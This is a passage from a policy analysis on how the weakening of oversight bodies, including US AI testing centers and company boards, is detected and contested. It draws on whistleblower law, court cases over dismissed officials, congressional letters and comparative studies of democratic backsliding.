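The recovery partly surprised the experts. In September 2025 they expected further decline by 2027, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). The first ratings in the next survey were higher than earlier forecasts, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). Bright Line Watch again described a partial rebound in its October 2026 survey. The 2027 forecast could still come true, but so far it looks like another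 case of the pessimism that Little measured.

Timing limits how useful any of these ratings are as warnings. V-Dem published its ratings for 2025 in March 2026, nearly 14 months after the inspectors general lost their jobs. Bright Line Watch recorded a sharp fall in its rating of American democracy within weeks of Trump's return, but a member of Congress couldn't tell from that single number which office to ask about.

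### What carries over to AI oversight

None of these forecasts or ratings covers the bodies that oversee AI. The Democracy Threat Index covers pardons, prosecutions and contempt of court. V-Dem rates whole countries, so its ratings could stay the same even if CAISSI closed.

A similar record for AI would be hard to build because there are so few overseers. If researchers followed 20 of them in several countries, and each had the 4 percent chance of serious erosion that V-Dem found for countries over two years, the researchers would expect fewer than one case every two years. They would need about 50 years to collect 20 cases. Erosion of single offices is probably much more common than the fall of a whole regime, and the American cases since 2025 suggest a far higher rate at present. But those cases come from one administration, and nobody knows whether the rate will be similar under the next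 president or in Britain.

The uncertainty would remain large even with more cases. If records showed 20 dismissals of the heads of AI oversight bodies, and serious erosion had followed five of them, the estimated precision of this warning sign would be 25 percent. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, and the range would be wider if most of the dismissals came from one government. An estimate this rough would still justify asking the government for documents.

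Researchers could get more cases by including overseers that have nothing to do with AI, such as the inspectors general whom Reagan dismissed in 1981 or Hungary's data protection commissioner, but they would then have to decide which past cases resemble the present one. AI forecasting systems in the Democracy Threat Index had the same problem when estimating the chance that a government will prosecute its opponents. Some used the rate since Watergate and others the rate in 2025 and 2026, which is very different. The problem is worse for companies, because most of the documented signs at AI developers come from OpenAI.

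The method behind the expert forecasts would transfer to AI oversight more easily than the numbers. People who follow AI policy could answer questions with deadlines and clear criteria, such as whether CAISSI will publish an assessment of an American company's model before July 2027, or whether a METR report will appear with redactions that METR calls unjustified. The median answer would probably be more accurate than most individual answers, as it was for political scientists. Little's correction for pessimism might not fit, though, because AI specialists may be more pessimistic than political scientists or, if they work with the companies, more trusting. It would take several dozen settled questions to measure their bias.

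## How erosion is detected

National scores like V-Dem's can't show that one AI testing center or company board has become weaker. Outsiders find that out in other ways. An auditor publishes a report, somebody compares two versions of a document, or an employee calls a reporter. How long this takes varies widely:

| Method | What came to light | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
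| Known deadline | The US government would keep its AI testing rules secret | August 1, 2026 | August 3, 2026 | 2 days |
| Insiders who talk | White House officials had ordered CAISI to delete an announcement | By May 12, 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
| Comparing drafts | Late changes had weakened California's AI safety law | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months |
| Information request | Officials approved early access to AI models before finishing the rules for it | From June 25, 2026 | After October 30, 2026 | At least 4 months |
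| Counting cases | Officials faced accusations of defying court orders in 57 lawsuits | From January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Structured assessment | Signs of authoritarian drift were accumulating in the US | From January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| Audit | The Pentagon's test office would fall behind new weapons | Cuts in May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Court testimony | Altman had allegedly misreported legal advice about a safety review | 2023 | Spring 2026, under oath | Over 2 years |

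Each row is a single case, so these delays aren't averages. They probably understate the typical delay, because the table can include only cases that have become public. The National Security Agency's wiretapping outside the intelligence court stayed secret for 50 months, so if a similar program had begun in 2025, it could still be secret.

### Audits, information requests and lawsuits

Auditors and inspectors can read an agency's internal records and question its staff, so they can find problems that officials have not made public. They are usually slow, because they have to gather evidence and let the agency comment before they publish. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office were public from the start, and GAO explained 13 months later what they would mean for new weapons. Inspectors can move faster, as the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) did when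 it reported the damage to oversight three weeks after Trump froze foreign aid.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Requesters have to guess which records exist, and the act doesn't cover Congress or private companies. Agencies can also refuse, but a refusal can be informative. In the lawsuit over the AI testing framework, the government released nothing, but the dates it gave for the withheld records showed that officials had approved early access before finishing the rules.

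In a lawsuit, a judge can order companies as well as agencies to hand over records, and witnesses testify under oath. The press had already described how Altman dealt with OpenAI's board in 2023, but Musk's lawsuit put Murati's account on the record under oath. That happened only because a wealthy competitor was willing to pay for the case. Lawyers also look for whatever helps their side win, so a trial may never cover what an overseer most needs to know.

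### Missing reports and altered documents

A missing report can be evidence, but only if somebody knew when to expect it. Trump's June 2026 order gave officials 60 days to write the testing framework, so reporters knew when to ask for it and learned within days that it would stay secret. CAISI had no publication schedule, so no report was overdue when it stopped publishing most of its assessments. The public learned of the halt only because officials told The Wall Street Journal.

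A late report is stronger evidence of suppression when the office usually publishes on time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a leader is suppressing an office's annual report, and that a suppressed report never comes out on time. If the office misses its deadline one year in ten without suppression, a missed deadline raises the chance of suppression to about 34 percent. If it misses every second year without suppression, the chance rises only to about 10 percent.

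The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No such law was in force when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025. Companies may redact their reports but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

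The public can't check whether companies meet every deadline in the law. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so only that office would notice if one didn't arrive.

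Comparing versions of a text takes little effort and shows exactly which words changed. It doesn't show why, and it misses changes in practice, such as an informal request to brief the White House. Two weeks after the governor signed California's SB 53, Luskin (2025) criticized the law's narrow definition of protected employees in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Winshell (2025) compared the successive drafts in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published when the law was three months old, and found that late amendments had narrowed whistleblower protection and dropped a requirement for outside audits. Legislators could still have acted on this comparison if someone had published it in the last week of the legislative session.

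### Trackers

Forethought proposes an automated tracker that would collect executive orders, agency directives, memos, emergency declarations, AI procurement decisions and reclassification decisions. Its operators would also regularly send agencies information requests about government AI and report the most important findings. Forethought guesses that some watchdog groups already do versions of this.

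Several organizations track some of the relevant records. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists AI bills in Congress. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, stores texts such as *California SB 53* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* dates each step in that law's history. Just Security and Lawfare track compliance with court orders. No public tracker appears to combine orders, memos, contracts and classification decisions about AI.

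Bills and executive orders appear in official publications, while an agency memo may surface only when somebody leaks it, and a decision to classify a document may never surface. An automated tracker would therefore detect a leader's formal acts well but miss many informal ones. It would still help spot combinations of events, such as an agency getting a new contract for an AI system in the same month that its inspector leaves. People would have to check its alerts, since the AI systems in the Democracy Threat Index also raised false alarms.

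### The Steady State's indicators

Former intelligence officers have adapted their old methods to democratic decline. The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift*, from a group of former US national security officials, sorts warning signs into six categories:

- weaker courts, legislatures and election bodies
- limits on the press and civil society
- manipulated elections
- politicized security forces
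- laws and emergency decrees that make authoritarian steps look legitimate
- state control of education

According to the document, these indicators "are not predictive in isolation" but give early warning when analysts combine them. Analysts also watch how quickly the signs accumulate and whether they reverse earlier democratic gains. In October 2025 the group applied this approach to the United States and concluded that the country was moving toward competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government tilts them in its favor.

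Combining signs is sensible, but several signs that come from one decision are still one piece of evidence. A bigger problem is that some indicators depend on the judgment they are supposed to inform. An observer has to decide whether the removal of a judge was "arbitrary" or an emergency decree lasted beyond a "reasonable" time, and supporters and opponents of a president will often disagree. The Steady State's members are open critics of Trump, and in Little's study the experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy made the worst forecasts. Only one of the listed indicators, the transfer of functions from independent agencies to the executive, comes close to describing what has happened to AI oversight.

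### Staff who report or leak

Insiders can reveal things that leave no public record, and can do so early enough to affect a decision. In October 2026 Politico published details of a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the bill would let the federal government block a model only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to block one. Anthropic responded that the bill reflected policies it had been advocating with lawmakers since June. The bill takes no power from an existing overseer, but it would limit a future one, and legislators can still change it.

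Public statements by named employees can have faster effects. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and US lawmakers from both parties called for new rules within the week, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Coxon was leaving the industry, but employees who want to stay have more to lose by speaking openly. If they speak anonymously, readers can't easily judge their claims.

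A dismissal can silence other employees even when its cause is in dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

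### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. That leaves a gap for AI, because a company can often take a serious risk without breaking any law. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, partly fills it in California. The main federal proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further:

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
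|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending |
| People protected | Employees, but not contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers they can report when no law is broken | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
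| Who can report those dangers | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Everyone the bill protects |

SB 53 is stronger where a company breaks its own promises. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a framework promises a safety review and an executive skips it, any employee can report that to the authorities. The law also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Directors must hear every quarter what came through it, which gives them information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's account.

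SB 53's whistleblower protections also have considerable weaknesses. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large developer, though others may have met it since. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about how federal officials are using a model can't report it as a catastrophic risk unless the use is illegal.

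A whistleblower's report also has to reach somebody who understands it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that an official who hears that a model could help make a bioweapon must be able to test the claim. It also notes that California's attorney general was hiring an AI expert. If the United States lacks such expertise, insiders might take their concerns to Europe instead.

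Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its sponsors argue that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from talking to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 they proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried in late September to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Congress had not finished the defense bill by mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). If neither the whistleblower bill nor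 the amendment passes before the new Congress meets on January 3, the sponsors will have to start again.

The federal rules matter more because Congress may replace California's rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. The draft package that the act came from has its own whistleblower section.

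The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 separately protects most federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific" danger. But courts have made it harder for people whose job is to find problems, such as auditors and investigators, to show that a boss punished them for a report they made as part of that job. According to Capitol Releases, Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have a 2026 bill to reverse this. It would help an official who tests AI models for the government and is punished for an unwelcome result.

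The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 doesn't cover intelligence staff. They can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who assesses it and sends it to Congress through the agency's head. To go to the intelligence committees themselves, they must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on how to do it. The law forbids reprisals but makes the president responsible for enforcing the ban. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, and Congress learned of it from the inspector general, Michael Atkinson. Trump later dismissed him. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security staff to speak to Congress, which would help most with AI systems that outsiders can't examine.

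### When the leader controls the source

Many methods of detecting erosion depend on the overseers that erosion weakens. In 2019, Congress learned of a problem through the inspector general, who was also an overseer. An audit needs auditors, and a missing report may go unnoticed if the office that should have asked for it has no staff. The US government's methods for spotting democratic collapse abroad included a framework at USAID, which the administration closed in 2025.

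In November 2026, four days after the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to testify, Trump extended this kind of control to private companies. Executive Order 14438 requires federal contractors to tell the White House about any request from Congress concerning their government work, and to withhold whatever officials decide is privileged. Agencies may cancel the contracts of companies that don't comply or bar them from future work. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). They include the main suppliers of AI, so a committee that asks OpenAI how an agency uses ChatGPT may get an answer that the White House has already reviewed.

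FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* reports that the administration says it can't share sensitive information with contractors if they may pass it on, and that members of Congress have been "harassing" private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed a right to keep their deliberations confidential, but this order lets the White House decide what is privileged before a committee sees it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional". She adds that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but doesn't protect a company from losing its contract for answering a committee's questions.

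Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) notes that the executive order sets no deadline for the White House's review and doesn't shield companies from contempt of Congress. A slow review alone could therefore hold up an investigation. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts lawsuits over whether procurement law allows the order.

For each oversight body, observers can list the sources that would show it had weakened and who could shut off each one. For CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, the Commerce Department controls the center's publications and its answers to Congress. It doesn't control the British institute that tests many of the same models, the reports that California law requires from the companies, or former employees. Two sources that each reveal half of all problems would together reveal three-quarters if they fail independently, but only half if one instruction from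 the White House can shut off both.

Public records requests take months, so the best time to file them is before anything seems wrong. Committees can ask agencies to commit to publication dates while relations are still good, so that a later failure to publish is a possible warning sign. Overseers can also see when a source of information is being closed off. Trump's order on contractors became public six weeks before Democratic committee chairs could issue their first subpoenas, which left them time to ask companies to preserve records and to look for witnesses who don't depend on a federal contract.

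## How erosion is contested, and with what result

Dismissed officials usually sue, and members of Congress who object usually start with a letter. In the American cases since 2025, judges have often sided with the officials, but few of those officials are back at work, and the letters have achieved even less.

### Inspectors general in court

Eight of the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in January 2025 sued on February 12. They argued that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act by giving Congress neither 30 days' notice nor specific reasons. According to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*, 29 Democratic senators filed a brief supporting them. The government answered that a president does not have to wait 30 days after telling Congress before dismissing an inspector general.

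Judge Ana Reyes agreed with the inspectors about the law but didn't reinstate them. She ruled on September 24, 2025, that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). If the inspectors had returned, Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. By the time of the ruling, he had nominated successors for four of the eight posts.

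Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth* lists no relief for the inspectors so far, though a court could still award the back pay they also requested.

The inspectors lost because the notice rule protected them for only 30 days. The lack of notice did more harm to Congress, which lost the chance to question the dismissals while the inspectors were still in office, but Congress was not a plaintiff. A notice rule is of little use unless someone is ready to act during the notice period.

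### The privacy board in court

Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the three Democrats whom Trump removed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, initially won in court. On May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton, a George W. Bush appointee, held that their dismissals were null and void, as Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported. The law does not explicitly protect the board's members from removal, but Walton concluded that Congress had intended to protect them. Otherwise, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. His order formally restored the three members the board needs for a quorum.

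The order lasted 41 days. On July 1 three appeals judges, all Trump appointees, suspended it. According to Bloomberg Law, they reasoned that a law has to restrict a president's removal power explicitly and that this one doesn't. The court later put the appeal on hold to wait for *Slaughter* and heard it on November 17, 2026, almost 22 months after the dismissals.

Both sides cite Congress's 2007 rewrite of the board's statute, which made the board independent after the White House had edited its first report. The members argue that Congress showed its intent by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from the statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Justice Department calls it "particularly implausible" that Congress restricted removal in that rewrite, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals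 court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

Because of the delay, Felten can no longer serve under Walton's order. His term had expired, and the order would have let him stay only until January 29, 2026, which passed while the appeal was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

The appeal also bears on how Congress could design an AI inspectorate, because the privacy board investigates and reports but can't punish anyone. If the judges held that Congress may protect the members of such a body, legislators could copy the model for AI. The judges may not reach that question, since they can rule for the government by finding that Congress did not protect the members in the statute.

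### Who kept their posts

| Official | First favorable ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inspectors general | September 2025, on the law only | None reinstated |
| Two privacy board members | May 2025 | Out of office, appeal undecided |
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | March 2025 | Case lost |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | September 2025 | In post while the lawsuit continues |
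| Michael Abramowitz, Voice of America | August 2025 | In post |

Wilcox's case ended on October 19, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) points out that such a refusal sets no precedent, but suggests that the justices see little reason to revisit the subject after *Slaughter*.

Voice of America, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, is the most encouraging case of protecting an overseer. In 2020 Michael Pack, who ran its parent agency under Trump, dismissed the heads of several networks, and members of both parties worried about the broadcasters' independence. Congress responded with a provision in the annual defense bill that barred anyone from removing a network's director without the approval of a seven-member advisory board. Trump vetoed the bill over other provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021.

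In January 2025 Trump dismissed six of the seven board members and left their seats empty. That summer the agency tried to move Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, to a management job in Greenville, North Carolina. He declined, and the agency told him he was fired. It didn't have the board's approval, and probably couldn't have gotten it with only one member left. On November 10, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously upheld an order that keeps Abramowitz in the post, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). They reasoned that the president remains in control because he can dismiss the board members who can dismiss the director.

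Congress could give the head of the government's AI testing center the same kind of protection. *Slaughter* concerned commissioners at the top of an agency, while a director who works under a cabinet secretary is a lower-ranking officer. The protection would be limited, because a president could fill the board with allies and a director can't do much without staff. Abramowitz kept his title, but the administration had put nearly all of Voice of America's employees on leave in March 2025.

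The ruling may not last either. Democratic presidents appointed all three judges, while the panel that ruled against the privacy board's members had three Trump appointees. A separate case could settle the question for lower-ranking officers. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a suit by two immigration judges dismissed in February 2025. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against them in March 2026, holding that Congress may not restrict the president's removal power. The federal appeals court that reviews the board's decisions agreed in June to hear the case with all its judges, which is unusual. The judges' lawyer says the government's argument is potentially broad enough to let a president dismiss every civil servant at will, which would include the engineers who test AI models.

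Anthropic won relief in court faster than any of the dismissed inspectors. It got its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, but lost in a second court in September.

### Letters from Congress

In August 2026 Ro Khanna gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until September 1 to explain what had happened at CAISI. Khanna asked about its directors and blocked reports, how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The propaganda question was shrewd because Trump's own AI Action Plan had ordered those tests. No published reply is known.

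The department was quicker to answer the press. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that on the day Chris Fall's resignation became public, a spokesperson told a conservative news site that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would "continue to oversee" the center and serve as its acting head. The statement didn't explain the halt to the reports.

Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to explain by August 26 why the Pentagon's test office had taken its reports offline. No published reply is known. Congress uses those reports when it decides which weapons to fund, and one coming decision is about Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. According to Military Times, officials expect it to cost about $175 billion, while outside estimates range from $1.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion over two decades.

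The Commerce Department's silence about the AI testing center is weak evidence that it has something to hide there, because an unanswered letter reveals less when a department often leaves requests unanswered. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren publicly demanded answers to requests still outstanding with Lutnick and the energy secretary, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

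Another letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on September 23, has received less attention from people who follow AI but may matter more to the AI testing center. The department revised its scientific integrity policy on August 19, six days after Khanna's letter. According to the letter the committee published, the new version dropped commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, and left out independent review of scientific work. That letter is about economic statistics, and no evidence links the revision to Khanna's questions. But the policy covers the whole department, including the center. If a superior asked a tester there to soften a finding, the tester would have one less written rule to cite in refusing.

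### What the November 2026 elections changed

All the letters described above came from Democrats, who were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. From January 3, 2027, Democratic committee chairs can require answers to the same questions. A subpoena may still take a long time to produce testimony. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. If a subpoena issued in January 2027 took as long, the testimony would come in about March 2029, two months after the next president's inauguration.

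The new Senate majority has a more immediate power over appointments. To remove Abramowitz lawfully, the administration would first have to refill the advisory board with nominees approved by the Senate, which after January 3 will require some Democratic votes. Filling the empty seats on the privacy board will also require Democratic votes, but if Democrats block Trump's nominees, that board will stay without a quorum and they will share the blame for its inactivity.

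Congress can set conditions every year in spending bills and the annual defense bill. The Voice of America rule became law that way, and Senators Grassley and Coons are trying to do the same for AI whistleblowers. But the president can veto these bills too, and the Democrats alone will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### States, a foreign institute and company staff

State officials had their clearest success against a company, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control. States have also kept passing AI laws despite Trump's order against them.

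Britain's AI Security Institute helped Congress indirectly. Khanna's letter quoted the joint British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. That assessment appeared in July, when CAISI was publishing very little. British involvement may have helped get it published, because half the team did not work for the US government.

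Staff pressure got results at OpenAI in May 2024, when the company dropped the non-disparagement clause in its exit agreements within days of press reports about it. But staff pressure doesn't always favor oversight. OpenAI's employees had earlier helped defeat the board that dismissed Altman.

### Why some democracies survived

The American cases are too recent to show whether resistance works in the long run. For *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell studied older cases, using V-Dem data to find five democracies that survived an elected leader's attack on democratic institutions. They matched each with a similar country where democracy broke down. Hungary is the comparison for both South Korea and Slovenia, so there are nine cases in all. The other pairs are India and Sri Lanka, Bulgaria and a different episode in India, and Ecuador and Turkey.

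In the late 2000s, South Korea and Hungary had both been democracies for more than 15 years, and V-Dem scored their electoral democracy at 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1. South Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, who took office in 2008, restricted the media and repressed the opposition. Viktor Orbán did much the same in Hungary from 2010 and also weakened the courts. South Korea's democracy recovered, but Hungary stopped being a democracy in 2018.

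The leaders' methods don't explain the difference. In all nine cases they restricted the media and civil society, and in several they filled oversight bodies with loyalists. Sato and colleagues likewise found that checks weakened in much the same order whether or not democracy survived.

Unlike the others, the surviving democracies had leaders who made serious mistakes. Economic mismanagement or high-level corruption brought people into the streets. The leaders responded badly, overestimating their own popularity and underestimating the institutions that could still stop them, and they lost office through an election or impeachment. In South Korea, for example, parliament impeached Lee's successor, Park Geun-hye, in December 2016 over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court removed her three months later. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly escaped blame by turning people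 against a common enemy.

Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they rest on nine mostly recent cases. Hindsight is also a problem, because whether a gamble looks like a blunder or a masterstroke depends on whether it cost the leader the presidency. The finding would be stronger if someone had judged the leaders' decisions without knowing the outcomes.

A mistake alone does not remove a leader from office. Park fell because parliament could impeach her and the court was independent enough to uphold the impeachment. People who respond to early-warning signs may not be able to stop a determined leader, but Park's case suggests they can try to keep oversight bodies working until the leader makes a mistake.

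### How often declines reverse

Williamson and colleagues cite a finding by Boese and colleagues that democracy survived in under a quarter of the episodes of backsliding from 1900 to 2019. Nord and colleagues, also at the V-Dem Institute, report much more hopeful figures in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025). They found that 52 percent of all declines in democracy since 1900 became "U-turns", meaning that a recovery closely followed the decline and was linked to it. Among declines in the last 30 years, 73 percent did. About 90 percent of the U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher.

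These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Declines counted | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 69 that began in democracies, 1900–2021 | Democracy never broke down | 10 percent |
| Boese and colleagues | Backsliding in democracies, 1900–2019 | Democracy survived | Under 25 percent |
| Nord and colleagues | All declines since 1900 | A recovery closely followed | 52 percent |
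| Laebens | 22 concluded cases of executive aggrandizement since 1989 | Democracy never broke down | 68 percent |

Nord's share is higher than those of Boese and Sato because a country can make a U-turn even after its democracy breaks down. Laebens's share is high because it excludes coups and invasions, and with them many of the breakdowns. Laebens's is the closest comparison for someone facing an elected leader today, though it rests on only 22 cases.

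A country can also recover while a particular overseer stays weaker than before. The EU's highest court ruled in favor of Hungary's data protection commissioner, but the commissioner never got the post back. The US intelligence court regained only part of its control over wiretapping.

### Hungary after Orbán

Whether Hungary counts as a success depends on the definition. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and Orbán lost power after 16 years. Hungary will still be listed as a failure in studies of whether democracy survived, but it may be listed as a success in studies of democratic U-turns if its democracy scores recover.

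Voting out a government doesn't automatically restore independent oversight. Hungary's parliament elects Constitutional Court judges for 12 years, so they can outlast the government that chose them. The new majority there holds two-thirds of the seats and can amend the constitution. Poland's government has been unable to do that since it replaced Law and Justice in 2023, and presidents allied with Law and Justice have blocked many of its reforms. In 2024 the government stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings, arguing that some of the judges hold their seats unlawfully. The Law and Justice government had also refused to publish a ruling in 2016.

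Magyar's majority can rebuild the court without anyone else's votes, so it can also fill the court with its own people. One good test is whether the government brings back the pre-2010 rule that most parties had to agree on new judges, and so gives up some of its own power.

### Did early warning help?

| Case | Warning | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general, 1981 | Reagan dismissed all of them | Members of both parties protested | Reagan rehired several |
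| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010 | Governing parties took over the choice of judges | The opposition objected | Court lost its independent majority in 2013 |
| Voice of America, 2020 | Pack dismissed network heads | Congress required a board's approval | Director still in post in 2026 |
| Greece's communications authority, 2021 | Parliament banned notices about wiretaps | The authority's president objected | Ban stood for three years |
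| OpenAI, 2024 | Plan to end the nonprofit's control | Two attorneys general intervened | Nonprofit kept control |
| CAISI, 2026 | Director out after four days | Letter from the minority four months later | No known reply |

These six cases aren't a random sample, but in each success the warning reached people who could still act on it, such as a Congress in which both parties were annoyed or officials who could go to court. In Hungary and Greece, the people who objected were right but didn't have the votes.

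Support from both parties may also have mattered. Members of both protested in 1981 and again in 2020, and in 2025 the White House released some of the inspectors general's money after senators from both parties complained. The letters about CAISI and the Pentagon's test office came only from Democrats. Whether bipartisan support made the difference is hard to establish, because legislators from the president's party may object only when the president is likely to back down anyway.

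The Voice of America rule didn't help the network heads who lost their jobs in 2020, but it was in place when a later official tried the same thing. An early warning can therefore help even when it comes too late for the first people affected, if legislators write the protection while they still remember why it is needed.

### The cost of reacting too soon

The American cases are a good reason to react to the first sign. CAISI lost its director and most of its public reporting so quickly that anyone who waited for a second, independent sign would have had almost no time left to respond. Hungary's Constitutional Court held out for almost three years, which left more time to wait for better evidence.

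Frequent alarms use up attention. Suppose a congressional committee sees 20 warning signs in a year, five of which point to real trouble, and has the staff for four full investigations. If it picks four at random, it will catch one real case on average. If it first sends letters asking about all 20, and the answers rule out ten of the harmless ones, four random investigations among the remaining ten will catch two real cases on average. This works only if agencies answer truthfully. An agency that ignores the letters makes it harder for the committee to find the real problems, even if that agency has nothing to hide.

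An opposition party also gains from describing every dismissal as an attack on democracy, and its supporters tend to believe it. Bright Line Watch's experts, who have less to gain, still overestimated the danger by a wide margin. If voters hear the same warning about a routine change of director and a defied court order, they may stop listening to both. Legislators can reduce this risk by objecting when their own party does the same thing. Few Democrats objected when presidents of both parties left the privacy board empty.

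Some responses, unlike a request for documents, can do more harm than the step that provoked them. Williamson and colleagues cite research by Cleary and Öztürk finding that democracy is likely to break down if the opposition tries to remove a leader by irregular means instead of waiting for the next election.

Protective rules can obstruct legitimate reform too. The law that kept Abramowitz in the post would also protect an incompetent director, and a president with good reasons for a change would have to wait for a board and the Senate. Congress could shorten the wait by letting a dismissal take effect unless the board objects within, say, 60 days. But a president who had emptied the board could then remove the director by waiting 60 days.
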